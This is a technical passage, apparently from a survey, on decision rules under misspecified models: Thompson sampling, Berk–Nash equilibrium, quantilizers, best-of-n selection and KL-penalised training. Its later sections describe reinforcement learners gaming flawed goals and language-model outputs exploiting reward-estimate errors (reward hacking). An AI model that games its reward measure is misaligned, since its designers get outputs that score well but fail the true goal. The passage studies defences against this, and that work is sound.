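If one of two options has a 99% chance of being the best, Thompson sampling has a 1.98% chance of a mistake, against 1% for choosing the favourite, so the factor is nearly two. Over many rounds, another policy could also gain by collecting better information. Sellke and Valiant account for this by induction on the number of rounds, showing that any policy's expected mistakes over n + 1 rounds are at least the sum of two parts. The first is half of Thompson sampling's chance of a mistake in the opening round. The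 second is the lowest achievable expected total for the other n rounds if the learner first observes one option, picked with Thompson sampling's probabilities, without that pick counting as a mistake. Thompson sampling's expected total is at most twice this sum.

No smaller factor is possible, even for two options. The result also holds when later rounds count for less. But it requires a correct prior under which the options are independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about the others. Every mistake also counts equally, whether the chosen option is slightly worse than the best or far worse.

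When the options are not independent, Thompson sampling can do much worse. Suppose one of 100 doors gives a reward of 1 in every round and the others give nothing. The learner can also use a round to read a sign, which gives no reward but shows which door is right. A learner using Thompson sampling never reads the sign, because reading it is not the best action for any parameter value. The learner instead opens doors until it finds the right one, which wastes 49.5 rounds on average, while reading the sign would waste only one. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which rules that look one step ahead do substantially better than Thompson sampling when the options are related.

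### When thinking takes time

A posterior draw may also be worth acting on because it is cheap, even if the learner gains no information from its choices. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, ask how many draws a person should take before deciding if each draw costs time. There are two options, and the favourite is right with probability p. A person who takes k draws and follows the majority chooses the favourite with some probability q, and is right with probability

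qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

With one draw, the probability q of choosing an option equals its posterior probability p. Psychologists call this probability matching. If one of two options has a 70% chance of being correct, probability matching chooses correctly 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

| Draws | Right with a 70% favourite | Right on average, favourites from 50% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| None (a blind guess) | 50% | 50% |
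| 1 | 58% | 67% |
| 3 | 61% | 70% |
| 5 | 63% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 70% | 75% |

On average, the first draw provides two-thirds of the improvement that unlimited draws would bring. Suppose the more probable of two options always has a 70% chance of being right, each action takes 10 seconds, a draw takes one second and an exact calculation takes 20. In an hour, a person who calculates exactly makes 120 decisions and gets 84 right. With one draw per decision, they make 327 and get about 190 right. With three draws they would get about 170 right, and with blind guessing 180. The exact calculation yields more right decisions than a single draw only if it takes less than about 3.3 seconds.

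Vul and colleagues calculate that if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, a single draw is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing. Letting people stop early when the first draws agree hardly changes the best average number of draws. They use these results to explain why people's median estimate of, say, how long a cake will bake is close to the Bayesian answer, while individual estimates are spread out like single draws from the posterior.

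The calculation assumes that the person can use the time saved to make more decisions of the same kind, so it doesn't justify hurrying a single important decision. It also compares a draw only with slower methods. If a learner can find the mode as quickly as it can take a draw, and the mode points to the favourite, acting on the mode is right 70% of the time and takes no longer.

### A slightly wrong prior

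These results assume that the posterior is right. A small error in it can completely change which action maximizes expected utility. In the earlier example, that action switches from B to A when p, the posterior probability of the first parameter value, rises above 4/9. If an error in the prior moves p from 0.44 to 0.45, a learner who maximizes expected utility switches from always taking B to always taking A, while a learner who acts on one draw takes A 45% of the time instead of 44%.

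Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of this stability. They measure the change in a distribution by total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the example, TV is 0.01. If a rule bases its choice on n posterior draws, its action probabilities change by at most n times the change in the posterior. The bound holds because we can pair the draws of two learners with slightly different posteriors so that each pair agrees with probability 1 − TV. All n pairs then agree with probability at least 1 − n·TV, and when they do, both learners act alike.

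The guarantee weakens as the number of draws grows and the rule approaches the expected-utility decision. A learner who averages over 100 draws takes A about 46% of the time when p is 0.44 and about 54% of the time when p is 0.45. This change is modest, but the guarantee would have allowed a change of any size here.

A stable choice can still be a bad one. Near the threshold, A and B are worth almost the same, so the sudden switch loses very little in a single round. If p is really 0.45, wrongly taking B loses 0.1. Stability matters more over many rounds, because a different action produces different data, which can affect every later choice.

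Simchowitz and colleagues bound the total effect for a learner who makes H choices. Let TV now be the distance between the true prior and the learner's prior, and let B be the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two options. The argument has four steps:

1. After the same history, the action probabilities under the two priors differ by at most n times the distance between the posteriors.
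2. Averaged over histories, the posteriors differ by at most 2·TV.
3. Over H rounds, a learner with the wrong prior therefore follows a different course with probability at most 2nH·TV.
4. A different course costs at most B in each round, or HB in total.

Thompson sampling uses one draw per round, so its expected loss from the wrong prior is at most

2H² · B · TV

With TV = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 0.02H². Over 10 rounds, the learner loses at most 2 of a possible 10. At 50 rounds the bound reaches 50, the most any learner could lose, so it is uninformative beyond that point. With 10 draws per choice, it is uninformative after five rounds.

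No proof could remove the H² from the bound, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct a pair of priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the bound. Their example has far more options than rounds and a very small error in the prior. Low prior probabilities are a particular problem for Thompson sampling. If the prior gives an option a one in 1,000 chance of being best, and results from the other options don't change this, the learner will take about 1,000 rounds on average to try it.

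Enough data will usually correct a wrong prior, so the bound is mainly useful for short runs, as when a news site can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. In such cases the learner can estimate the prior from earlier tasks of the same kind. In one simulation, each task had six options and ten rounds, and the options came in two groups of three with highly correlated rewards. A learner that estimated only the average rewards from earlier tasks did better than one using the original wrong prior, but its performance levelled off well below that of a learner with the correct prior. A learner that also estimated the correlations came close to the performance of the learner with the correct prior after 5,000 earlier tasks. Halving the error in the estimated prior takes about four times as many tasks.

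### When the choices affect which model wins

A wrong likelihood can cause losses that never end. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what Thompson sampling does with two options and two models. Each model predicts an average reward for each option, and the rewards have normal noise with a variance of 1. Neither model needs to be right. Call the model that recommends option 1 model 1, and the other model 2. Each time the learner takes an option, the log-odds in favour of model 1 change on average by

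½ [(error of model 2)² − (error of model 1)²]

where the errors are the gaps between the true average reward of that option and the models' predictions. The evidence therefore favours the model with the better prediction for the option that the learner took. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Uniform dominance.** One model predicts better for both options, and the posterior settles on it.
- **Self-defeating.** Each model predicts worse than its rival for the option it recommends, and the posterior never settles.
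- **Self-confirming.** Each model predicts better than its rival for the option it recommends, and the posterior settles on one of them, depending on chance.

If both models recommended the same option, the learner would simply take it every time.

Dai and colleagues list zero long-run regret per round under uniform dominance, but this is true only if the winning model ranks the better option first. Suppose the true average rewards are 0.5 and 0.4. A model that predicts 0.4 and 0.45 is closer to the truth on both options than one that predicts 1.5 and 1. The posterior settles on the closer model, which leads to the wrong action, as the best fit did with the earlier payoff curve. The learner takes option 2 from then on and loses an average of 0.1 per round.

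### Models that refute themselves

Keep the same true rewards but use two models that are each too optimistic about the option they recommend.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Model 1 predicts | 1 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 predicts | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average change in the log-odds of model 1 | −0.125 | +0.175 |

When model 1 is more probable under the posterior, the learner mostly takes option 1. The rewards average 0.5, as model 2 predicted, so model 2 becomes more probable. The learner then takes option 2 more often and gets 0.4 on average, which is much closer to model 1's prediction of 0.3 than to model 2's prediction of 1. Model 1 becomes more probable again, and the cycle continues however much data the learner collects.

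The long-run share of each option follows from the last row of the table. The log-odds keep returning to the same range, so their average change must be zero. If the learner takes option 1 in a fraction f of rounds, then

−0.125f + 0.175(1 − f) = 0

which gives f = 7/12, or about 58%. The learner takes the worse option in the other 42% of rounds and loses 0.1 each time. Its regret is therefore about 42 after 1,000 rounds and 417 after 10,000. This is linear regret, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With a correct model, the regret per round would have fallen towards zero.

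Dai and colleagues show how this could happen to a firm that sets prices. Suppose the firm believes that sales are either 10 minus the price or 8 minus the price, so the best price is either 5 or 4. In reality customers are more sensitive to price, and sales are 11.25 minus 1.5 times the price. At a price of 5 the firm sells 3.75 units on average, closer to the second model's prediction of 3 than to the first's 5. At a price of 4 it sells 5.25 units, closer to the first model's 6 than to the second's 4. Sales at each price therefore favor the model under which the other price is best. The firm charges each price about half the time, although 4 always brings in more revenue, and an outsider might think that demand was changing.

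If the firm overestimates how sensitive its customers are, this endless switching cannot occur. The posterior settles on one model, and the firm settles on one price.

### Models that confirm themselves

Now suppose each model is exactly right about the option it recommends and too pessimistic about the other.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Model 1 predicts | 0.5 | 0 |
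| Model 2 predicts | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average change in the log-odds of model 1 | +0.08 | −0.08 |

When one model becomes more probable than the other, the learner more often takes the option that is best under that model, and the results make the model more probable still. The posterior ends up with nearly all its probability on one model. If that is model 2, the learner takes option 2 from then on and loses 0.1 per round.

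In this example, the chance of settling on model 1 is exactly its prior probability. If the posterior probability of model 1 is π, Thompson sampling takes option 1 with probability π and gets a reward that fits model 1. Otherwise it takes option 2 and gets a reward that fits model 2. The models' predictions differ by 0.4 for each option, so both results are equally informative. The evidence therefore favours each model as often as the learner expects, and the average of π over many runs never changes. Since π ends at 0 or 1, a learner who starts at 50% becomes certain of one model but settles on the worse option in half of all runs, which is as often as it chose that option at the start.

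### Berk–Nash equilibrium

For data that arrive regardless of what the learner does, the posterior usually settles on the pseudo-true parameter. When the learner's actions determine the data, the pseudo-true parameter depends on the actions, and the actions depend on what the learner believes. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a stable combination of the two. For a single learner, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a way of acting and a belief that meet two conditions:

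1. The actions are optimal given the belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to the parameter values with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, weighting each action by how often the learner takes it.

If the parameter set contains the true value and the data can distinguish the parameter values whichever action is taken, the definition reduces to ordinary optimal behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a Bayesian learner's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

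In one example, an instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance. The second performance is independent of both the first and the feedback, so students who did badly tend to improve and students who did well tend to do worse. An instructor who overlooks this concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. In equilibrium, the instructor criticises even some above-average performances, and would criticise nearly every student if the penalty for unfair criticism were almost zero.

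Both outcomes of the self-confirming example are Berk–Nash equilibria. A learner who takes only option 2 sees data that fit model 2 perfectly, and option 2 is the best choice if model 2 is true. The definition does not determine which equilibrium a learner will reach. A learner using Thompson sampling reaches each with a definite probability, and Dai and colleagues describe this as a way of selecting among them.

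They place the self-defeating case outside the framework because neither the actions nor the beliefs settle. Even so, the long-run share of each option in the example above matches an equilibrium in which the learner mixes its actions. If the learner takes option 1 in 7/12 of rounds, both models have an average squared error of 0.15, so any division of belief between them meets the second condition. With a probability of 5/12 on model 1, both options appear to be worth about 0.71, so mixing is optimal. Thompson sampling produces the same shares, but its posterior does not settle at that belief. The posterior keeps moving, and the probability of model 1 averages 7/12.

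Some problems have an equilibrium only if the agent mixes actions. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 and would sell 34 or 2 units on average, so 2 is the better price. The monopolist believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, with an intercept from 33 to 40 and a slope from 3 to 3.5, but the true line lies outside those limits. After charging only 2, the monopolist's best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10, so raising the price looks profitable. After charging only 10, every best-fitting line makes a price of 2 look better. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 in 35 of every 36 periods and 10 in the other.

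### Other rules face the same problem

Randomness does not cause these losses. Dai and colleagues remark that their classification depends on how well each model predicts the results of each option, so it also applies to other rules that act on the posterior. The choice of rule affects how the posterior fluctuates, or how likely each final outcome is. The table compares three rules in the two examples, starting from equal prior probabilities.

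| Rule | Self-defeating example: share of rounds on option 1 | Self-confirming example: chance of settling on option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the mode | 58% | 50% |
| Average over the posterior each round | 58% | about 70% |
| Act on one draw | 58% | 50% |

The first column is the same for every rule because the average change in the log-odds is zero under each of them. A learner who acts on the mode switches options when the probability of model 1 crosses 50%, and one who averages switches at about 42%, but both must take option 1 in 7/12 of rounds to keep that average at zero.

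In the self-confirming example, averaging does better because the learner starts with option 1, the better option. When the models are equally probable, the average predicted value is 0.3 for option 1 and 0.2 for option 2. But if model 1 predicted 0.3 for option 2 instead of 0, a learner who averages would start with option 2 and settle there more often than not.

With more than two models, the learner may rule out some and keep switching among the rest. Dai and colleagues show that endless switching among all the models becomes unlikely as the number of models grows. It requires a mixture of beliefs at which the evidence, on average, favors no model over another. If the evidence is equally likely to point in either direction for each model and option, the chance that such a mixture exists is 2^(1−M) for M models, or one in 512 for 10 models. Real models often share errors, so this is only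 a rough guide.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

Endless switching is at least a warning, because the posterior would normally settle on one of the models if that model were right and the data could distinguish it from the others. A firm can also check for the problem directly by comparing its models' predictions with actual sales at each price separately.

A learner stuck with a self-confirming model gets no such warning. Once the posterior has settled on model 2, the learner takes only option 2. Model 2 predicts those rewards correctly, so no check of these data can reveal that the model is wrong about option 1. The learner would have to try option 1 deliberately, and under Thompson sampling this happens less and less often as the posterior concentrates on model 2. About 50 tries of option 1 would give an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% level, that its average reward differs from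 the 0.1 that model 2 predicts.

The learner could avoid both problems by giving each option its own unknown average reward. That model would be right in both examples, and Thompson sampling would eventually favour option 1. But the learner would then learn about each option only from its own results, which would be impractical in the network of 184,756 routes. There the learner has to assume that routes with roads in common have related travel times, and the details of that assumption affect how well it does. When Russo and colleagues simulated traffic that slowed many roads at once, a learner that modelled these shared delays did substantially better than one that treated delays on different roads as independent.

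## Randomising over actions and guarding against the worst case

Acting on a posterior draw cannot help if every parameter value in the model leads to a bad action. A learner who distrusts the model can instead randomise over the actions themselves, or choose the action with the highest worst-case expected utility when the posterior may be wrong by up to a stated amount. These rules usually give up some expected utility under the posterior for a guarantee, and each guarantee depends on something the learner must know.

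### When a random choice has the better guarantee

In the earlier payoff table, action A pays 10 if the first parameter value is true, B pays 8 if it is not, and each pays nothing otherwise. A learner who does not trust the posterior at all cannot rule out a payoff of zero from either action. Suppose the learner takes A with probability α. The expected payoff is 10α if the first value is true and 8(1 − α) otherwise. The smaller of the two is highest when they are equal:

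10α = 8(1 − α), so α = 4/9

The expected payoff is then 40/9, or about 4.44, whichever value is true. The earlier proof that randomising cannot help does not apply here, because it relies on ranking actions by a single set of probabilities, and this learner has none.

Posterior sampling takes A with probability 0.4, which guarantees 4.0. This is close to the best mixture, which takes A with probability 4/9, but only by coincidence, because 4/9 comes from the payoffs and 0.4 from the posterior. If the posterior gave the first value a probability of 0.9, posterior sampling would take A 90% of the time and guarantee only 0.8.

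A learner who partly trusts the posterior may believe only that the probability of the first value lies in some range. If the range is 0.3 to 0.6, A guarantees 3.0, B guarantees 3.2 and the mixture still guarantees 4.44. If the range is 0.3 to 0.42, B is better throughout and guarantees 4.64, so randomising would lower the guarantee. Randomising helps when the range extends to both sides of 4/9, where the two actions are worth the same.

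If the posterior is right, the mixture is worth 0.36 less than B, which is then worth 4.8. Mixing A and B also has no benefit if there is an action C that yields 6 whatever the truth is, because C alone guarantees more than any mixture that includes A or B.

### Before and after the draw

An obvious objection to the mixture is that its guarantee holds only before the draw. Once the draw selects A, the learner is about to take an action that may yield no reward, and it trusts the posterior no more than it did before.

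The reply is that the guarantee applies to the average payoff over draws with the truth held fixed, and that this average sometimes matters. If the learner faces 100 such decisions and draws separately for each, the average payoff will be about 4.44, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5, even if an opponent who knows the rule sets the truth before each draw. For a single decision, the learner can say only that the chance of getting nothing is at most 5/9 whatever the truth is, whereas with a fixed action it could be 100%. Someone who cares about the outcome of that one draw may reasonably find this unpersuasive.

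Watson and Holmes describe the minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950, as a game against a hostile Nature, who chooses the worst parameter value in reaction to the learner's action. The mixture guarantees nothing if Nature can see the result of the draw before choosing. Watson and Holmes object that the rule ignores all the evidence about which parameter values are plausible. Most later rules therefore limit how far the truth can depart from something the learner already has.

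### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 for AI systems whose stated goals omit some of what their designers care about. It works as follows:

1. Choose a reference distribution over actions, such as how often a competent person would take each one.
2. Rank the actions by estimated utility.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together hold a fraction q of the reference probability.
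4. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to its reference probability.

With q = 1, the learner imitates the reference distribution. As q approaches zero, the learner takes the highest-ranked action that the reference distribution allows.

Let D(a) be the reference probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of taking it, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. Discarding the lower-ranked actions multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

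Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference distribution. The proof does not use the estimates, so the bound holds however wrong they are. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000. If a disastrous action had the highest estimate, a learner that takes the action with the highest estimate would cause a disaster every time.

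In the payoff-curve example, the learner fits a straight line to a curve and chooses x = 1, where the true payoff is 0.50, although it is 0.67 at x = 2/3. Suppose the reference distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The fitted line rises, so the top fraction q consists of the settings from 1 − q to 1. Their average true payoff is 0.5 + 0.5q(1 − q).

| q | Settings the learner draws from | Average true payoff | Average the model predicts |
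|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.545 | 0.725 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Every q strictly between 0 and 1 does better here than either extreme. The fixed action x = 0.75, the midpoint of the top half, does better still and yields 0.656, but the fitted line gives the learner no reason to choose it.

The result also depends heavily on the reference distribution. Suppose settings can go up to 2, where the payoff is −2, and the reference distribution is uniform from 0 to 2. Its average payoff is zero, but its top half now runs from 1 to 2 and averages −0.5. Quantilizing therefore does worse than imitation, though better than choosing x = 2.

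MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, notes that quantilizers also do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions under the reference distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The proof suggests one reason for the trouble with repeated games. A learner who quantilizes separately at each of 10 steps with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference distribution. If the harm comes from the whole sequence, the bound is useless. Quantilizing over complete plans brings the factor back down to 10, but then the learner must rank complete plans.

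### How far to trust the estimates

A smaller q raises the average estimate but weakens the protection. Suppose the estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the reference distribution, are never too low, and are too high by k on average. The top fraction q has an average estimate of 100 − 50q, and the average overestimate within it is at most k/q. The guaranteed average utility is therefore

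100 − 50q − k/q

With k = 1, the best q is about 0.14, which guarantees 86. Imitation guarantees 49, and q = 0.01 guarantees less than zero. With k = 10, the best q is about 0.45 and the guarantee falls to 55.

*Another view of quantilizers* explains why no other rule has a better guarantee when the learner knows only the average overestimate under the reference distribution. An adversary would put all the error on the actions whose probability the learner had raised most relative to that distribution. If the learner takes an action 50 times as often as the reference distribution would, the loss from overestimation can reach 50 times the average overestimate. The learner's best response is to cap this multiple and take the actions with the highest estimates as often as the cap allows, as a quantilizer does.

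Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers estimates that can also be too low. If they are never too low by more than c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, and quantilizing is still the best rule. The fitted line in the payoff-curve example is right on average over the range and never too low by more than 0.125. With q = 0.5, the guarantee is 0.625 − 0.125 = 0.50, the same as the average payoff of the reference distribution. The true average was 0.625, which is more than the learner could have been sure of.

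If the estimates can be too high by only a limited amount but too low by any amount, either full optimisation or pure imitation gives the best guarantee, and nothing in between does. If they can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed goal. In the first, a car should reach a finish line, but the learner's goal rewards being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot should hop forwards, but the goal rewards leaning. In the third, a pinball player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer does not want. Human players supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task, and the quantilizers learned to imitate the demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed goal.

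Quantilizers did better on the true goal than reinforcement learning in all three tasks. With reinforcement learning, the car parked on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forwards and fell over. But imitating all the demonstrations worked slightly better than quantilizing in the car and pinball tasks. Quantilizing was clearly better than imitation only in the robot task, with q = 0.01. The theory gave quantilizers a guarantee only in the pinball task, so the experiments support avoiding full optimisation more than they support the theory.

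### Sampling and search at equal estimated utility

A quantilizer avoids extreme estimates, so part of its advantage could come from optimising less. A fairer test compares actions that have the same estimated utility but were found by the learner in different ways.

Two researchers ran an informal experiment of this kind with small neural networks. One network served as the true utility function. As the estimate, they used a second network of the same design, trained to match the first network's values at 50 random points. They then drew a million random points and made a second set by moving each point uphill on the estimate for 50 steps. Among points with nearly equal estimates, the moved points fairly consistently had lower true utility than the random ones. When they instead trained the second network to match the true function's slopes, the moved points did significantly better than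 the random ones.

Whether sampling or climbing is safer depends on the shape of the errors. Suppose the estimate has one genuine peak and one false peak of the same height. The top of the genuine peak covers 1% of the points, and its slopes lead up from 10% of them. The top of the false peak covers only 0.1%, but its slopes lead up from 30%. A learner that samples points until it finds a high estimate lands on the false peak about 9% of the time, while one that climbs from a random point to a peak lands there 75% of the time. If the false peak had the narrower base, climbing could be safer. Copying the slopes accurately presumably helped because climbing follows them.

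Training a model can also differ from filtering its outputs because the model may be too rigid to learn to produce what the filter selects. Suppose an essay's score is the sum of its evidence and its rhetoric, but only evidence has real value. With full effort, a model would average 1.0 on evidence or 1.2 on rhetoric. It divides its effort equally, so its essays average 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If the two parts vary independently and by the same amount, the essays that score 1.2 average 0.55 on evidence. If training can change only how the model divides its effort, it moves all the effort to rhetoric, and the essays then average 1.2 but contain no evidence. The example assumes an unusually rigid model, and a more flexible one could learn to write essays like those that passed the filter.

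### Choosing the best of n outputs

Best-of-n selection is a common way to filter a language model's outputs. The model writes n answers, and the learner keeps the one with the highest estimated reward, usually according to a second network trained on human preferences. The probability that a given answer appears among the n draws is at most n times its reference probability, so the expected harm is at most n times that of the reference model. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same bound.

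For the same bound, a quantilizer chooses answers with slightly higher estimates than best-of-n does. The chosen answer is at the 95th percentile on average for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and at the 91st for best-of-n with n = 10. Best-of-n is easier to use because the learner does not need to know where the top tenth begins. In the payoff-curve example, best-of-n averages 0.60 with three or four uniform draws and 0.57 with ten.

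Drawing more answers eventually does harm if the reward estimate is far too high for a few of them. Suppose one answer in 1,000 gets the maximum estimate of 1 but is worthless. The others have accurate estimates spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Answers drawn | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
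| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as a fall in the true reward below its level at some threshold, while the estimated reward and the KL divergence from the reference model keep rising beyond that threshold. In the table the threshold is about 31 answers, but a learner who saw only the estimates would have no reason to stop there.

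*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n with an ideal n can be as good as any method, but only if the reference model covers high-quality answers unusually well. Under more realistic coverage it has no tight guarantee, and with large n it is vulnerable to reward hacking. The paper proposes a pessimistic alternative that accepts or rejects candidates at random, with probabilities that allow for errors in the estimates. This method's performance is provably optimal and does not decline as the number of candidates grows.

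These results are for the average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead use the win rate, which is based on comparing answers in pairs and is closer to how engineers train reward estimates. Best-of-n can still be hacked when judged by win rate, but they give a simple variant that provably avoids hacking and keeps optimal statistical performance. They also prove that earlier approaches are suboptimal for the win rate, so the best method depends on which measure is used.

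### KL penalties and heavy tails

Engineers can also train the model itself to earn high estimated rewards while staying close to a reference model. The usual objective is

average estimated reward − β · KL divergence from the reference model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If r(a) is the estimated reward of output a, the best possible model gives each output a probability proportional to

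D(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

Best-of-n and quantilizers use only the ranking of the estimates, but this formula uses their size, so a single huge error can dominate it. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write any of a million ordinary sentences, with estimated rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, or one faulty sentence with an estimated reward of 100,000. A learner that samples from the sentences scoring above 99 will pick the faulty one about once in 10,000 times. With a KL penalty, the faulty sentence gets more than half the probability unless β is above about 7,200. But a β that large barely changes the relative probabilities of the ordinary sentences, raising their average reward only from 50 to 50.1.

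Capping the rewards solves the problem in this case. With a cap of 100 and β = 1, the average capped reward is 99 and the faulty sentence appears one time in 10,000, much as with filtering. But this requires knowing where to set the cap, and a cap does not remove errors below it.

The problem is more general when errors have heavy tails. Suppose the reward estimate for one output in a million is too high by at least a million. Raising the total probability of such outputs to one in 1,000 adds at least about 1,000 to the average estimate, while the KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.006. If the errors were standard normal, raising the probability of errors above 5 to one in 1,000 would give a similar KL divergence but add only about 0.005. With heavy tails, a model can therefore have a very high estimated reward while staying very close to the reference model. In this example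 99.9% of the outputs are no better than before, so almost all the apparent gain is false. If the remaining 0.1% are dangerous, the model can do harm even though its KL divergence is small.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the gap between the measure and the true goal. When that gap has a long tail, optimising the measure can work against the goal. This matches the earlier finding that a learner needs to know whether the errors or the true values have the heavier tails.

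### The worst distribution near the posterior

A learner can also guard against a wrong posterior without using a reference distribution over actions. Watson and Holmes consider every distribution within a KL divergence C of the posterior. For each action, they find the highest expected loss under any of these distributions, and the learner takes the action for which this loss is lowest. With C = 0 this is the expected-utility decision, and as C grows it approaches Wald's rule.

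If L(a, θ) is the loss from action a when θ is true, the worst distribution for a is proportional to

p(θ | y) · exp(λ L(a, θ))

where λ increases with C. To see why, replace the limit on the KL divergence with a penalty, so that an opponent maximises the average loss minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the posterior. Rearranging the terms turns this into a constant minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the distribution above. The opponent does best when that divergence is zero, which means choosing that distribution.

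Statisticians call this exponential tilting. The solution to KL-penalised training has the same form, but there the learner tilts its outputs towards high estimated reward, while here an imagined opponent tilts the parameter values towards high loss.

In the A/B example, the loss is minus the payoff. With C = 0.05, the worst distribution for A lowers the probability of the first value from 0.40 to 0.25, which gives A an expected payoff of 2.5. The worst distribution for B raises that probability to 0.56, which gives B an expected payoff of 3.5, so the learner still chooses B. If another action always paid 4.5, a learner maximising expected payoff under the posterior would still choose B, whose expected payoff is 4.8. A learner guarding against the worst case would choose the other action once C exceeded about 0.003.

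The rule is deterministic only because the learner considers only fixed actions. If the learner can randomise, taking A with probability 4/9 has a better guarantee than always taking B once C exceeds about 0.004, because the opponent can then move the probability of the first value past 4/9.

Watson and Holmes regard the choice of C as an open problem. One of their suggestions is to consider values of C up to the point where 1% of the posterior draws hold 99% of the tilted probability. For a normal posterior and a loss that is linear in the parameters, the maximum is about 11.

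That is too small to help in the payoff-curve example. The worst-case payoff at setting x is the height of the fitted line minus √(2C) posterior standard deviations of that height. The standard deviation is twice as large at the ends of the range as in the middle, so a large enough C moves the learner away from x = 1. But with 1,000 observations, the learner stays at x = 1 until C reaches about 56, and reaches x = 2/3 only when C is about 167. The posterior narrows as data accumulate while the error of the straight line stays the same, so both figures grow in proportion to the number of observations and a fixed C offers less protection.

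The learner could instead allow for errors in the predicted distribution of payoffs at each setting. The true distribution at x = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.125 from the predicted one. Allowing for errors of that size lowers the forecast there from 0.75 to 0.50, which is correct. But it also lowers the forecast at every other setting by 0.25, so x = 1 still ranks first and the learner still chooses it.

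### Treating every model as an approximation

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, distinguish a decision maker's doubt about which of several models is best from the suspicion that all of them are wrong. They use the term "structured models" for those that someone has built for a reason, such as a set of climate models. All other probability distributions are unstructured, and serve only to represent ways the structured models could fail.

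An action's value is its expected utility under the worst distribution of either kind, after adding a penalty for the distance between that distribution and the nearest structured model. The penalty makes far-fetched distributions less useful to an imagined opponent. If it is λ times the KL divergence, the value of action a simplifies to the lowest value, over the structured models q, of

−λ · log E_q[exp(−u/λ)]

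where u is the utility of the result and E_q is the average under model q. (Here λ is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller λ means more caution.) As λ grows without limit, the formula becomes the ordinary expected utility under the worst structured model. The decision maker then has no fear that all the models are wrong.

Suppose there are two structured models for the A/B example. One gives the first column of the table a probability of 0.3, and the other gives it 0.5. A third action always yields 3.5.

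| Criterion | A | B | Sure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst structured model, fully trusted | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Worst structured model, λ = 10 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Average over the two models, λ = 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

In the second row, fear of misspecification changes the choice from B to the sure payment. The third row uses a Bayesian version that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also describe. It applies the same formula to each model but then averages the results, here with equal weights, and the choice is B again.

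The main version is pessimistic because of an axiom they call caution. They assume that one action clearly beats another only if it has the higher value under every structured model. When an uncertain action does not clearly beat a sure payment, caution requires the decision maker to take the payment. Dropping the axiom allows less extreme ways of combining the models, including averaging.

The Bayesian version requires the decision maker to assign probabilities to models they believe are all false. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret each probability as the degree of belief that a model is the closest approximation to the truth among those available. Barring ties, exactly one model is the closest, so these probabilities can sensibly add up to one. This interpretation suits a posterior that concentrates on the pseudo-true parameter.

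Their criterion does not fix the payoff-curve example either. For normally distributed payoffs, it subtracts the variance divided by 2λ from the mean. The noise has the same variance at every setting, so the criterion subtracts the same amount everywhere and the learner still chooses x = 1. The criterion would help if the model predicted more variable payoffs at the settings where its predictions were most wrong.

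### What each rule requires

| Rule | What the learner must supply | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case mixture | The payoff of each action under every possible truth | An opponent sees the draw, or the list of possible truths is incomplete |
| Quantilizer | A reference distribution with little average harm, and q | The reference distribution includes dangerous actions |
| Best-of-n | A reference model that produces good answers often enough, and n | Large n finds answers that exploit errors |
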